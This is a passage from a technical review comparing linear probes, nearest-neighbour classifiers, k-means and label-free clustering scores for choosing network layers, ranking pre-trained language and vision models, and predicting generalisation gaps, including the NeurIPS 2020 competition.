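In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored the layers of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of tests for text vectors. The models included Mamba, which processes text without attention, and transformers such as Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

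The tasks covered classification, clustering and reranking (ordering texts by how well they match a query). MTEB scores classification with a simple trained classifier and clustering with k-means. The main curve averages all 32 tasks, so a peak in the middle layers does not show that a probe and k-means would score highest at the same layer.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran MTEB on each layer of newer models and scored these tasks separately. The models were Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two trained to produce text embeddings. Classification scores rose through the early layers, fell or stalled around the middle and recovered near the top. Clustering scores generally rose with depth, without the dip or stall in the middle, but they were jagged because a small movement of the vectors can send many texts to a different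 k-means cluster. The measures therefore disagree most in the middle of these models, and which layer scores best on clustering may be partly chance.

The two studies conflict about the middle layers. Skean and colleagues argue that these layers keep enough information while discarding low-level noise. Rizwan and colleagues found a weak region at 40–60% of the depth, where a probe also had the most trouble identifying which word a vector came from. The studies used different models, so neither result refutes the other. Both found that the last layer is often not the best, though in Rizwan and colleagues' models the best layer was usually among the last few.

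The best layer also depends on how researchers combine the vectors of many words into one. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed 25 text models on 13 datasets. Across all ways of combining the vectors, 42.2% of classification runs peaked in the first third of the network. When they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, the best layer was in the first third in 61.1% of runs. When they used the special token that stands for the whole text, the best layer was in the last third in 66.8% of runs. A curve from averaged vectors is therefore poor evidence about the best layer for the special token.

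For the encoder models in this study, the final layer was the best in 23.5% of cases, and the best layer beat it by 3.0 points on average. Finding the best layer normally takes labels, but Batra and colleagues designed a rule that needs none. It scores each layer on three measures of the vectors' spread and local structure, plus a built-in preference for layers about four-fifths of the way through the network. The rule gained 1.2 points over the final layer, or 40% of the gain from always choosing the best layer. Removing any one of the four components made the rule worse, so the gain did not come from the depth preference alone.

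## Ranking pre-trained models by each measure

Several research groups have used these low-compute measures to rank pre-trained models, in pools of seven to 260, and checked whether the rankings agree with one another and with results on other tasks.

### How closely the three rankings agree

Marks and colleagues used the same typical settings for every network and found a correlation of 0.99 between the kNN and probe rankings. The 26 networks were all ResNet-50s or ViT-B/16s that other groups had pre-trained on ImageNet.

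A high correlation is easy to reach in this pool because the models differ so much in quality that almost any sensible measure would rank the best above the worst. Their kNN accuracies run from 12%, for a 2016 method trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, to 76%.

Models of similar quality are a harder test of these measures. Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, compared six self-supervised ResNet-50s whose linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet all fall between 68% and 75%. They also ran k-means with one cluster per class and scored it by matched accuracy. The table gives ImageNet accuracies in per cent, with ranks in brackets.

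| Model | Linear probe | kNN | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2 (1) | 63.7 (1) | 31.8 (3) |
| SwAV | 74.9 (2) | 61.1 (3) | 28.7 (5) |
| Barlow Twins | 71.8 (3) | 62.9 (2) | 34.9 (2) |
| MoCo v2 | 70.0 (4) | 58.6 (4) | 38.3 (1) |
| SimCLR | 69.0 (5) | 54.6 (5) | 29.8 (4) |
| SimSiam | 67.9 (6) | 53.7 (6) | 26.2 (6) |

The linear probe and kNN rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair of models, but k-means moves MoCo from fourth place to first. We calculate a rank correlation of 0.49 between kNN and k-means.

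The number of clusters may be part of the reason. DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV learn by sorting images into clusters, and the versions tested here use 3,000 of them, while k-means had to use 1,000. Gwilliam and Shrivastava repeated k-means with 3,000 clusters and gave each cluster the label of its most common class. This raised DeepCluster-v2's score by 11 points to 43.0%, and a supervised network's score by 7 points. The 3,000 clusters that DeepCluster-v2 had learned scored 54.4%, so the network's final layers separated groups that k-means did not.

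Their tables cover six more datasets of closely related classes, such as car models and bird species. We used these tables to calculate the rank correlations across the same six models.

| Dataset | kNN and probe | kNN and k-means | Probe and k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Aircraft | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Cars | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
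| Dogs | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Flowers | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Birds (NABirds) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The probe and k-means agree less than any other pair of measures on every dataset except Flowers, where they tie for the lowest agreement. We would expect this from how the measures work, because kNN uses labels, as the probe does, and unweighted distances, as k-means does.

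The low k-means accuracies for cars are mostly noise. All six lie between 8.0% and 8.8%, so tiny differences decide the ranks. MoCo's lead on ImageNet is more reliable, because it is more than 3 points on 50,000 test images.

### Supervised networks rank higher on distances

Gwilliam and Shrivastava also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. Unsurprisingly, it came first on ImageNet by every measure. On the aircraft photographs it came sixth of seven by the linear probe, third by kNN and first by k-means. On the cars it came fourth by the probe and first by both kNN and k-means.

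Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, found a similar pattern when they compared 13 self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one. When they fitted logistic regression to the whole aircraft training set, the supervised network came sixth of 14. In smaller tests, they used five aircraft classes with 20 labelled images of each and assigned every new image to the nearest class mean. The supervised network came first in these tests, with 68.9% accuracy against 62.7% for the best self-supervised model.

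Training on labels pulls examples of each class together, and some of that compactness probably carries over to new classes that resemble the training classes. A linear probe gains less from compactness because it can ignore the directions in which a class is spread out. But Ericsson and colleagues' two tests also used different numbers of labels, which alone can change how models rank. Supervised encoders do not always have an advantage either, as Lowe and colleagues found no significant difference between supervised and self-supervised encoders when they clustered fine-grained datasets.

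The supervised network would be a good choice for an aircraft image search tool, which relies on distances. For someone with thousands of labelled aircraft images, a network that the linear probe ranks above the supervised one would be a better choice.

### What normalisation changes

The correlation of 0.99 depends on normalising the features. Marks and colleagues normalised them over the training images for kNN and used batch normalisation for the probe. The accuracies below on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, show how large the effect of normalisation can be.

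| Model | Probe, raw features | Probe, normalised | kNN, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 39.0% | 84.0% | 70.2% |
| SimSiam | 7.8% | 83.9% | 68.1% |
| SimCLR | 70.4% | 79.9% | 64.0% |
| MaskFeat | 6.4% | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jigsaw | 29.2% | 42.4% | 27.3% |

With raw features, the linear probe ranks SimSiam below the jigsaw method from 2016. Normalising the features raises the probe's rank correlation with normalised kNN from 0.3 to 1, so both rank these five models in the same order.

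Rescaling the features cannot change the accuracy of the best unpenalised probe, but researchers usually fit probes by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, which may stop far short of the best one. If every feature is ten times smaller, each step changes the probe's scores 100 times less, because the weights move a tenth as far and each weight then multiplies a feature a tenth as large. Rescaling all the features by the same factor doesn't change the nearest neighbours. Consistent with this explanation, normalising MoCo v2's features more than doubled its probe accuracy on Caltech-256, while its kNN accuracy went from 70.4% to 70.2%.

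Marks and colleagues found that normalisation mattered most for masked-image models such as MaskFeat, which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. This is probably because their training loss depends only on how well the network predicts the missing patches and never compares whole-image vectors, so nothing pushes the features towards similar scales. DINO and SimSiam both learn by matching views of an image, but DINO neither gained nor lost from normalisation, while SimSiam gained as much as any model in the table. The type of training is therefore only a rough guide to which models need normalisation.

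Normalising can also reduce accuracy. SimCLR's kNN accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 55.6% to 51.9%, perhaps because normalising magnified features that carry little information about the class.

Batch normalisation improves fine-tuning when the run is short. It raised MaskFeat's accuracy from 7.7% to 43.7% with 1% of ImageNet's labels, and from 56.5% to 64.8% with 10%. It made little difference over a long run on the full dataset, where the network can adjust the scale of its own features.

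### Predicting results on other data

In Marks and colleagues' tests on eleven other datasets, the ImageNet probe and ImageNet kNN were the two best predictors on average (0.85 and 0.84).

ImageNet rankings predicted model rankings better on new categories than on new styles. On datasets with new categories, the ImageNet kNN ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the kNN ranking on the new data, compared with 0.95 for the ImageNet probe and only 0.62 for full fine-tuning on ImageNet. Whether the new classes were broad or narrow made no notable difference. All the correlations were lower on ImageNet-D, the set of images in new styles, perhaps because a ranking from photographs does not test whether a model relies on shape or on photographic texture.

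The best predictor of how models ranked after fine-tuning on other datasets was instead their accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is because the other datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on a tenth of ImageNet. The ranking after full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a rather poor guide, with a correlation of 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles. Several models had almost the same accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet but differed widely on other datasets.

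All of these tests are classification tasks. Ericsson and colleagues covered 40 tasks of several types and found that ImageNet probe accuracy became a much weaker predictor of performance as the tasks became less like ImageNet classification. They report Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits the scores.

| Task on new data | Correlation with ImageNet probe accuracy |
|---|---|
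| Classification with many labels, linear probe | 0.93 |
| Classification with many labels, fine-tuned | 0.86 |
| Classification with few labels, familiar kinds of image | 0.83 |
| Classification with few labels, distant kinds of image (such as satellite photographs and X-rays) | 0.61 |
| Object detection, frozen encoder | 0.79 |
| Object detection, fine-tuned | 0.33 |
| Estimating the orientation of surfaces | 0.43 |
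| Labelling every pixel with a class | 0.19 |

Labelling pixels requires information about where things are, and a network can score well on ImageNet while discarding that information. A kNN score on ImageNet ranks models much as the linear probe does, so it probably doesn't measure whether a network keeps that information either.

### Choosing a model to fine-tune

In *Which Model to Transfer?* (2020), Renggli, Susano Pinto and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by choosing the wrong pre-trained model. They took 46 image models and 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. For each task, they picked a model using a proxy that takes little compute, fine-tuned it, and compared the result with the best that any of the 46 models achieved after fine-tuning. The comparison required training 8,740 networks.

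The score is relative regret, the share of the chosen model's errors that the best model would have avoided. If the best model reaches 90% accuracy and the chosen one reaches 86%, the regret is 4/14, or 29%.

The simplest strategy is to use the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy for every task. When the pool was limited to networks no larger than a ResNet-50, or to models trained on specialised subsets of a larger dataset, this strategy's regret exceeded 25% on about 30% of the tasks. A linear probe on the new task did better in those pools because it could identify the right specialised model. In the full pool of 46 models, the probe and the ImageNet ranking won about equally often.

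The single nearest neighbour matched the linear probe on half of the datasets and was slightly worse on the rest. Both did badly in a pool of different architectures all trained on ImageNet.

The probe did worst on artificial tasks such as finding the position of a shape in a picture. This is probably because a network trained to recognise objects wherever they appear keeps little information about position in its final vector, and fine-tuning can restore it. Sampling error must also have made the ranking less reliable. With 200 validation images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many good models.

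Renggli and colleagues recommend fine-tuning two models, the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy and the one with the best probe score, and keeping whichever does better. In the pool of smaller networks, this strategy made 36% fewer errors on the shape-position task than fine-tuning the probe's top two choices. It needs only one extra fine-tuning run, so it makes sense whenever the two measures rank different models first and there is enough compute.

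### Scores that use no labels

Arputharaj and colleagues tested whether measures that use no labels could rank 260 vision models on six datasets. They determined the true ranking separately with a least-squares probe with a small fixed penalty and with a single-nearest-neighbour classifier based on cosine similarity. Some results changed considerably depending on which test they used.

The table gives rank correlations with accuracy for the condition number, mentioned in the section on nearest neighbours, and for Self-Cluster, which measures how much the vectors bunch together in a few directions.

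| Dataset | Condition number, probe | Condition number, kNN | Self-Cluster, probe | Self-Cluster, kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.53 |
| ImageNet | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Food-101 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| Places-365 | 0.37 | 0.04 | −0.27 | −0.60 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −0.36 |

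The condition number predicts linear-probe accuracy on several datasets but mostly fails to predict kNN accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore call its correlation with probe accuracy an artefact of the least-squares solver.

This explanation is incomplete, because a high condition number should make a least-squares solution less stable and so less accurate, but here the models with higher condition numbers scored better. Condition number and accuracy may both rise with the number of features. In the researchers' simulations the condition number grew with the number of features, and extra features usually help a linear probe more than they help nearest neighbours. Comparing only models with the same number of features would test this. Either way, the condition number seems to track something specific to the probe.

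### Clumping is different from clustering by class

The name Self-Cluster suggests that a high score is good, yet it goes with lower accuracy. The measure first rescales every vector to length 1. If m is the average squared cosine similarity between two different points and d is the number of features, the score is

Self-Cluster = (m − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

(This is a simplified form of the paper's definition, which is printed without the squares that the matrix norms need.) The score is 0 if the vectors are spread evenly in all directions, and 1 if they all lie along one line through the origin. It does not depend on class labels.

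Suppose 100 equally common classes each shrink to a single point, all at right angles, in a space of 1,000 dimensions. K-means can recover these classes perfectly. But two random points share a class only 1% of the time, so m is about 0.01 and Self-Cluster is about 0.009, almost the same as for points with no structure.

Now suppose we add the same vector to every point, at right angles to all the class directions and three times as long as the original vectors. All the Euclidean distances stay the same, so k-means still finds the classes. But the points now lie in similar directions from the origin, so the cosine similarity between different classes rises from 0 to 0.9, and Self-Cluster rises to 0.81.

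Many supervised vision transformers in the study had Self-Cluster scores near 1, and some were among the more accurate models. As a result, the measure predicted accuracy only for some types of training. Its correlation with probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 was −0.81 among the 32 self-supervised models and −0.03 among the 209 supervised ones.

The correlations are stronger under kNN partly because Self-Cluster and the kNN test both use cosine similarities between pairs of points. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore used the linear probe for their more detailed analysis.

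Pooling different architectures can also make a useful measure look weak. RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the vectors effectively use, had a correlation of only 0.24 with probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 across all the models, but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four architecture families.

Intrinsic dimension, estimated from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, was the most consistent label-free measure. Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. On CIFAR-100 the correlation was similar for the linear probe (−0.60) and kNN (−0.55), but the correlation was much weaker for scenes and satellite images.

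### Clusters that are easy to learn

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, combined all the ingredients of kNN and clustering into one label-free score, called CLID. It is computed as follows:

1. Run k-means on the vectors, with the square root of the number of images as the number of clusters. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, that is about 224.
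2. Treat the cluster numbers as if they were labels, and measure how accurately a single-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts them for held-out images. This accuracy is the cluster learnability.
3. Estimate the intrinsic dimension.
4. Rescale both numbers to run from 0 to 1 across the models being compared, and add them.

The number of clusters matters because the extremes are uninformative. The classifier is always right with one cluster and almost always wrong with one cluster per image.

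Across 28 self-supervised models, cluster learnability had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with kNN accuracy on ImageNet, and intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.12. The sum of the two measures had a correlation of 0.92.

Adding intrinsic dimension to cluster learnability helps a surprising amount, given that intrinsic dimension predicts almost nothing by itself. If the two measures have about the same spread, these three correlations imply a correlation of about −0.56 between them, so vectors that fill more dimensions tend to have clusters that are harder to learn. Among models whose clusters are equally learnable, the one with more dimensions is therefore usually better.

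This appears to conflict with Arputharaj and colleagues' results, where lower intrinsic dimension correlated with higher accuracy even among self-supervised models (−0.46 on ImageNet). Both results may be right, because the two pools contain different models and Arputharaj and colleagues did not hold cluster learnability fixed. Lu and colleagues suggest that lower dimension is a good sign in supervised networks, while a self-supervised network needs enough dimensions to represent many possible distinctions.

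They also tested CLID on seven other datasets using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. CLID averaged 0.70, close to the 0.71 for accuracy measured with ImageNet's labels. A test of how well kNN could predict an image's rotation averaged 0.52. Combining CLID with ImageNet accuracy gave 0.74.

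These are good results for a score without labels, but cluster learnability uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, and Lu and colleagues judged it on ImageNet against nearest-neighbour accuracy, so the correlation might have been lower with a linear probe. CLID also rescales its parts across the pool of models, so adding or removing an extreme model changes every score and can reorder the other models.

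### Clusters that respect the labels

Clustering can also use the labels from the start. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) did this for language models in *DIRECTPROBE*, because the accuracy of a trained probe depends on the classifier and on chance. On one of their tasks, retraining the same classifier changed its accuracy by as much as 8 points.

The DirectProbe algorithm starts with every labelled training example as its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that have the same label. It skips a merge if the new cluster's convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all its points, would overlap a cluster with a different label. It stops when no allowed merges are left.

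If the clustering produces one cluster per label, a flat boundary can separate every pair of labels in the training set. Zhou and Srikumar tested five models on part-of-speech tagging with 17 tags. Four of them, including ELMo and two sizes of BERT, ended with 17 clusters, while RoBERTa-large ended with 1,487.

Despite this apparently large difference, a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, against 100% for the others. A few stray points can block many merges, so the number of clusters is a strict test of perfect separability but a poor measure of how far a model falls short of it.

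The clusters can also classify new examples, by assigning each to the nearest cluster. This rule beat the single-nearest-neighbour classifier for every model and task. The example of the two long bands suggests why. With only a few labels per band, the nearest labelled point is often in the wrong band. But the convex hull of each band's labelled points covers the whole stretch between the outermost ones, so any test point in that stretch lies inside the right cluster, and the rule can misclassify only points near the ends.

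On each of five language tasks, this rule's accuracy also correlated highly with the accuracy of the best classifier Zhou and Srikumar could find. Each correlation covers only five models, so it is modest evidence that DirectProbe would rank a larger pool correctly.

It also outputs the smallest gap between clusters with different labels. Fine-tuning BERT to identify the relation between two nouns widened this gap from 0.42 to 4.73 and raised the best accuracy from 86.9% to 90.0%. But the gap depends on the scale of the vectors, so multiplying them all by ten would widen it tenfold without making the labels any easier to predict. The gap is more useful for predicting which pairs of labels a model will confuse than for choosing the best model.

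### Scores for the newest vision encoders

Developers report probe scores much more often than kNN scores. Marks and colleagues surveyed 23 papers introducing self-supervised methods and found that 18 gave a linear probe result on the pre-training dataset and six gave a kNN result. None gave a kNN result on another dataset.

Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear probes to the largest DINOv3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, on 12 small classification datasets. It averaged 93.0%, against 93.9% for AM-RADIOv2.5, a smaller model trained to imitate several other encoders. DINOv3 was ahead on five datasets, behind on six and level on one. Most of the difference in the averages comes from Caltech-101 and aircraft, where DINOv3 trailed by 4.0 and 3.5 points. Both models scored above 99% on CIFAR-10 and Flowers, which leaves too little room to tell them apart on those datasets.

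Siméoni and colleagues compared the layers of this model using a linear probe on three benchmarks and a method without training on two others. Because each benchmark had only one kind of test, we can't tell from this comparison whether the best layer would be the same for probes and distances.

Even probe scores are hard to compare across the DINOv3 family. According to *CanViT* (2026), the developers released an ImageNet classifier only for the largest model and reported the smaller models' accuracy only on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the validation images. *CanViT* reports new probes for five smaller models, with the loss, learning rate and other settings chosen separately for each. All five matched or exceeded the developers' ImageNet-ReaL scores. A published probe score can therefore understate the accuracy a model's vectors allow, and a small gap between two developers' figures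 may reflect how carefully each tuned its probe.

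## Predicting the gap between training and test accuracy

The rankings so far relied on labelled examples that the encoder had not trained on. Sometimes the only labelled data are the training examples, and researchers have to use them to predict which of several networks will be most accurate on new examples of the same classes. Training accuracy does not help, because many networks classify nearly all of their training examples correctly. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe pairs of networks with the same architecture that both reached 100% accuracy on the training set but differed by up to 20 percentage points on test images.

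### The competition

Jiang and colleagues ran a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to find better predictors of the generalisation gap. Contestants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images, but no test images, and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger gap.

There were 550 convolutional networks, divided into eight tasks. The networks in a task shared a dataset and a general design but differed in settings such as depth, width, batch size and weight decay. The organisers trained nearly all of them to above 99% training accuracy, so ranking them by gap is almost the same as ranking them by test accuracy. Contestants could download tasks 1 and 2 and see their scores on tasks 4 and 5 during development. Tasks 6 to 9 decided the winner, and each team could submit only once for those. (There was no task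 3.)

### Why the score was not a rank correlation

Kendall's coefficient, the obvious way to score an entry, can reward a measure that only tracks something simple, such as a network's depth. On the competition's forum, charlesmartin14 (2020), in *explain the baseline behavior*, asked why the official scores looked so different from rank correlations. An organiser replied by describing a hypothetical measure that tracks depth perfectly but gives random values to networks of the same depth. Deeper networks usually generalise better, so with three depths this measure would have a coefficient of around 0.33, although it contains no information beyond depth.

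*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) puts the problem in causal terms. Changing a setting can lower both the measure and the gap without the one causing the other. The organisers therefore used conditional mutual information, which tests what a measure adds once the settings are known:

1. Choose two settings, such as learning rate and depth, and group together the networks that have the same values of both.
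2. For every pair of networks in a group, record which has the larger measure and which has the larger gap.
3. Calculate how many bits the first answer gives about the second, average over the groups, and divide by the number of bits needed to state the second answer.
4. Repeat for every choice of two settings and keep the lowest result, multiplied by 100.

If a measure orders 80% of the pairs in every group the same way as the gap, it scores 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits out of 1, or about 28 out of 100. Ordering 90% correctly gives 53, and 70% gives 12. The depth measure scores about 0 because its ordering is random within any group that has a fixed depth.

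The score ignores direction, as the organiser confirmed, so a measure that orders 80% of pairs the wrong way round also gets 28. The contestant found that training accuracy averaged 7.6 on the two public tasks, ahead of 5.5 for a baseline called sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly). Yet in seven of nine subsets of networks, higher training accuracy went with lower test accuracy.

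The same thread suggests that a measure with a low score can still be useful. Sharpness scored 0.5 on task 1, but its Kendall coefficient within each subset of that task was between 0.49 and 0.82. This is probably because its scale differs between subsets, so it ranks similar networks well and dissimilar ones badly.

### The winning entry

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, won by multiplying a clustering score by an error rate. The clustering score is the Davies-Bouldin index:

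DB = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ

K is the number of classes, Sᵢ is the spread of class i (the root of the average squared distance from its mean), Mᵢⱼ is the distance between the means of classes i and j, and the maximum is over all classes j other than i. DB is low when classes are tight and far apart. For the two long bands, each spread is √33.3 = 5.77 and the means are 2 apart, so DB is 5.77. Standardising the features lowers DB to 1. For two equally spread classes, DB is twice the square root of the CDNV, so it is close to a measure of neural collapse.

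A ratio suits this purpose because multiplying all of a network's activations by ten leaves it unchanged. Natekar and Sharma calculated it on small batches of training images and averaged the results. On most tasks they got better scores by averaging over the other classes instead of taking the maximum.

The error rate is the share of blended images that the network misclassified, where each blend is the pixel-by-pixel average of two training images from the same class. Blending images from different classes is a common training technique, but a network that has never trained on such blends will probably do badly on them however well it generalises. Same-class blends are closer to what the network has learned.

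The product averaged 22.9 on the four final tasks, roughly what a measure would score by ordering 77% of pairs correctly. Much of its lead came from task 6, a set of flower photographs, where it scored 44.0. Natekar and Sharma had also submitted a measure based on the distance from blended images to the nearest class boundary, which scored 11.5 on that task. On the other three final tasks, the product averaged 15.9 and the boundary measure averaged 14.7. The boundary measure had been well ahead on the earlier tasks 2, 4 and 5.

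It is also hard to tell how much the clustering part contributed. On task 2 (house numbers), DB alone scored 8.0, the blends alone 22.8 and the product 32.1. On task 1 (CIFAR-10), the blends and the product both scored 0. Natekar and Sharma had limited access to the final tasks and report only combined scores for them.

The general version of DB used the network's first layer. On the public tasks, using the third layer from the end instead raised the score from 1.8 to 25.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 8.0 to 22.2 on house numbers. But Natekar and Sharma chose that layer knowing the networks and the scores, so the higher figures are optimistic. They found the first layer more suitable for comparing networks with different architectures. They avoided the layer just before the output because its classes may be compact in every network, whatever the gap.

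**Other clustering scores.** Natekar and Sharma also tried the silhouette and the Calinski-Harabasz index, which divides the variance between classes by the variance within them. They report that DB worked best but give neither figures nor a reason. For two classes of equal size and spread, the Calinski-Harabasz index is (N − 2)/DB² for N points, so it would rank networks exactly as DB does. Any advantage of DB over Calinski-Harabasz must therefore come from how the two scores combine many or unequal classes. Calinski-Harabasz pools all the classes, so one distant class can raise it while two others overlap. DB gives more weight to close pairs of classes, where a network is most likely to make mistakes. The silhouette's tendency to shrink towards 0 in high dimensions may also have made it less predictive.

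All three scores used the true classes as their groups, so the result is no evidence that unsupervised clustering can predict the gap. K-means on the same first-layer vectors might have found quite different groups.

### Clusters inside a class

*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) proposes that networks generalise better when they keep different kinds of example within a class apart, which would mean that compact classes do not always indicate good generalisation. For example, a network trained to recognise "flowers" might still separate roses from tulips.

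Carbonnelle trained more than 500 networks on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes, varying eight settings. Nearly all of them came close to 100% training accuracy. Three of the five measures need labels for the narrower classes:

- how far the network's confidence in the broad class drops along the line between two images from different subclasses, compared with two from the same subclass;
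- how well single neurons separate one subclass from the rest of its broad class;
- the silhouette of the subclasses within each broad class, using cosine distance.

The other two measures need only the ordinary labels. The simpler one takes each neuron's standard deviation over the images of one class, divides it by the neuron's standard deviation over the whole training set, and averages the 30 highest ratios for each class. The earlier paper *Intraclass clustering* (2021) presented four measures of the same kind.

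Carbonnelle scored the measures with a Kendall coefficient, calculated on networks that differ in one setting at a time and then averaged over the settings. The table compares the neuron ratio with the best of four versions of sharpness.

| Networks | Neuron ratio | Best sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, 20 broad classes | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| VGGs, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

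Even a single neuron per class gave a correlation of 0.78 with generalisation on CIFAR-10. The subclass silhouette reached 0.70 on the broad classes. Carbonnelle chose some details, such as medians over means and cosine over Euclidean distance, because they gave slightly better correlations on these networks, so the figures are probably a little high.

Carbonnelle treats a high neuron ratio as good, while Natekar and Sharma treat a low DB as good. These views conflict for one neuron and two classes of equal size and spread, where the squared ratio is DB²/(1 + DB²), so the two measures rise together. Both can still work because they measure different parts of the network. DB averages over a whole layer, usually the first, while the ratio uses only the few most varied neurons anywhere in the network. The ratio fell sharply in the layer before the output, where classes contract. A network could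 have well-separated classes overall and also a few neurons that distinguish roses from tulips within a single flower class. Testing both measures on the same networks would show whether one adds anything to the other.

### Later measures on the same networks

The organisers published the networks afterwards, and several groups tried to beat the winner. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) used the input margin, the distance from a training image to the nearest image on one of the network's class boundaries. Plain input margins predicted test accuracy badly, with a Kendall coefficient that averaged 0.24 and was negative on two tasks. Reaching the nearest boundary often means changing an image in ways that real images never vary, such as altering the black border around a handwritten digit.

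Mouton and colleagues searched for the decision boundary only along the few directions in which the training images vary most, using between three and eight principal components per dataset. This raised the average coefficient to 0.66, compared with 0.51 for margins measured at the first hidden layer. The measure is weaker when networks differ in depth. On task 1, margin was clearly related to test accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relationship differed between the two groups.

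Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, predicted the gap more directly, by making their own test set. A GAN is an image generator trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. They trained a GAN on each task's training images, generated new labelled images, and used the drop in accuracy from the training images to the generated ones as the prediction. The table gives conditional mutual information scores.

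| Task | Natekar and Sharma | Mouton and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 39.4 | 62.6 |
| 2: house numbers | 32.1 | 51.1 | 34.7 |
| 4: CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 31.8 | 21.5 | 52.8 |
| 5: CINIC-10, without | 15.9 | 5.1 | 53.6 |
| 6: flowers | 44.0 | 30.5 | Not tested |
| 7: pets | 12.6 | 12.6 | Not tested |
| 8: clothing | 9.2 | 13.5 | 30.3 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, training images randomly flipped and cropped | 25.9 | 51.5 | 33.5 |

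The constrained margins averaged 27.0 on the four final tasks, against the winner's 22.9, but scored lower than the winner on tasks 4, 5 and 6. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021), which tracks how accuracy falls as the training images are increasingly distorted, averaged 23.6. The order of these three is uncertain because there are only four tasks and the scores vary so much between them.

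The synthetic test sets beat the winner on all six tasks where Zhang and colleagues tried them. They skipped the flowers and pets tasks because the GAN did not train well on small datasets with uneven classes, and flowers was the winner's best task. Mouton and colleagues point out that the method does not explain which property of a network makes it generalise.

Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, predicted the size of each network's gap as well as how the networks rank by gap. They linked neurons whose activations were correlated, starting with the strongest correlations and then adding weaker ones, and recorded the points at which separate groups of neurons merged and loops of linked neurons formed and filled in. They then fitted a linear model to predict the gap from the averages and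 standard deviations of these points. The scores below are R² on networks left out of the fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average gap.

| Measure | Task 1 (CIFAR-10) | Task 2 (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (Natekar and Sharma) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Second place (robustness to altered training images) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Third place (graphs built from internal representations) | 0.45 | 0.72 |
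| Ballester and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The winner's measure was useless on one set of networks and excellent on another, consistent with its score of 0 on task 1 in the competition. The test covers only the two public tasks, but it is fairly strong evidence that a measure's success on one family of networks may not carry over to another.

### Probes and neighbours on training images

Linear probes and kNN classifiers are poor candidates for predicting the gap if they use only the training images. A network's last layer is itself a linear classifier on its input vectors. If the network classifies 99% of its training images correctly, some linear probe on those vectors must do so too, and a fitted probe would score close to 100% on all 550 networks. A kNN vote has the same problem. Even if each image is excluded from its own vote, its neighbours mostly share its label because training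 has already pulled the classes together in the last layers.

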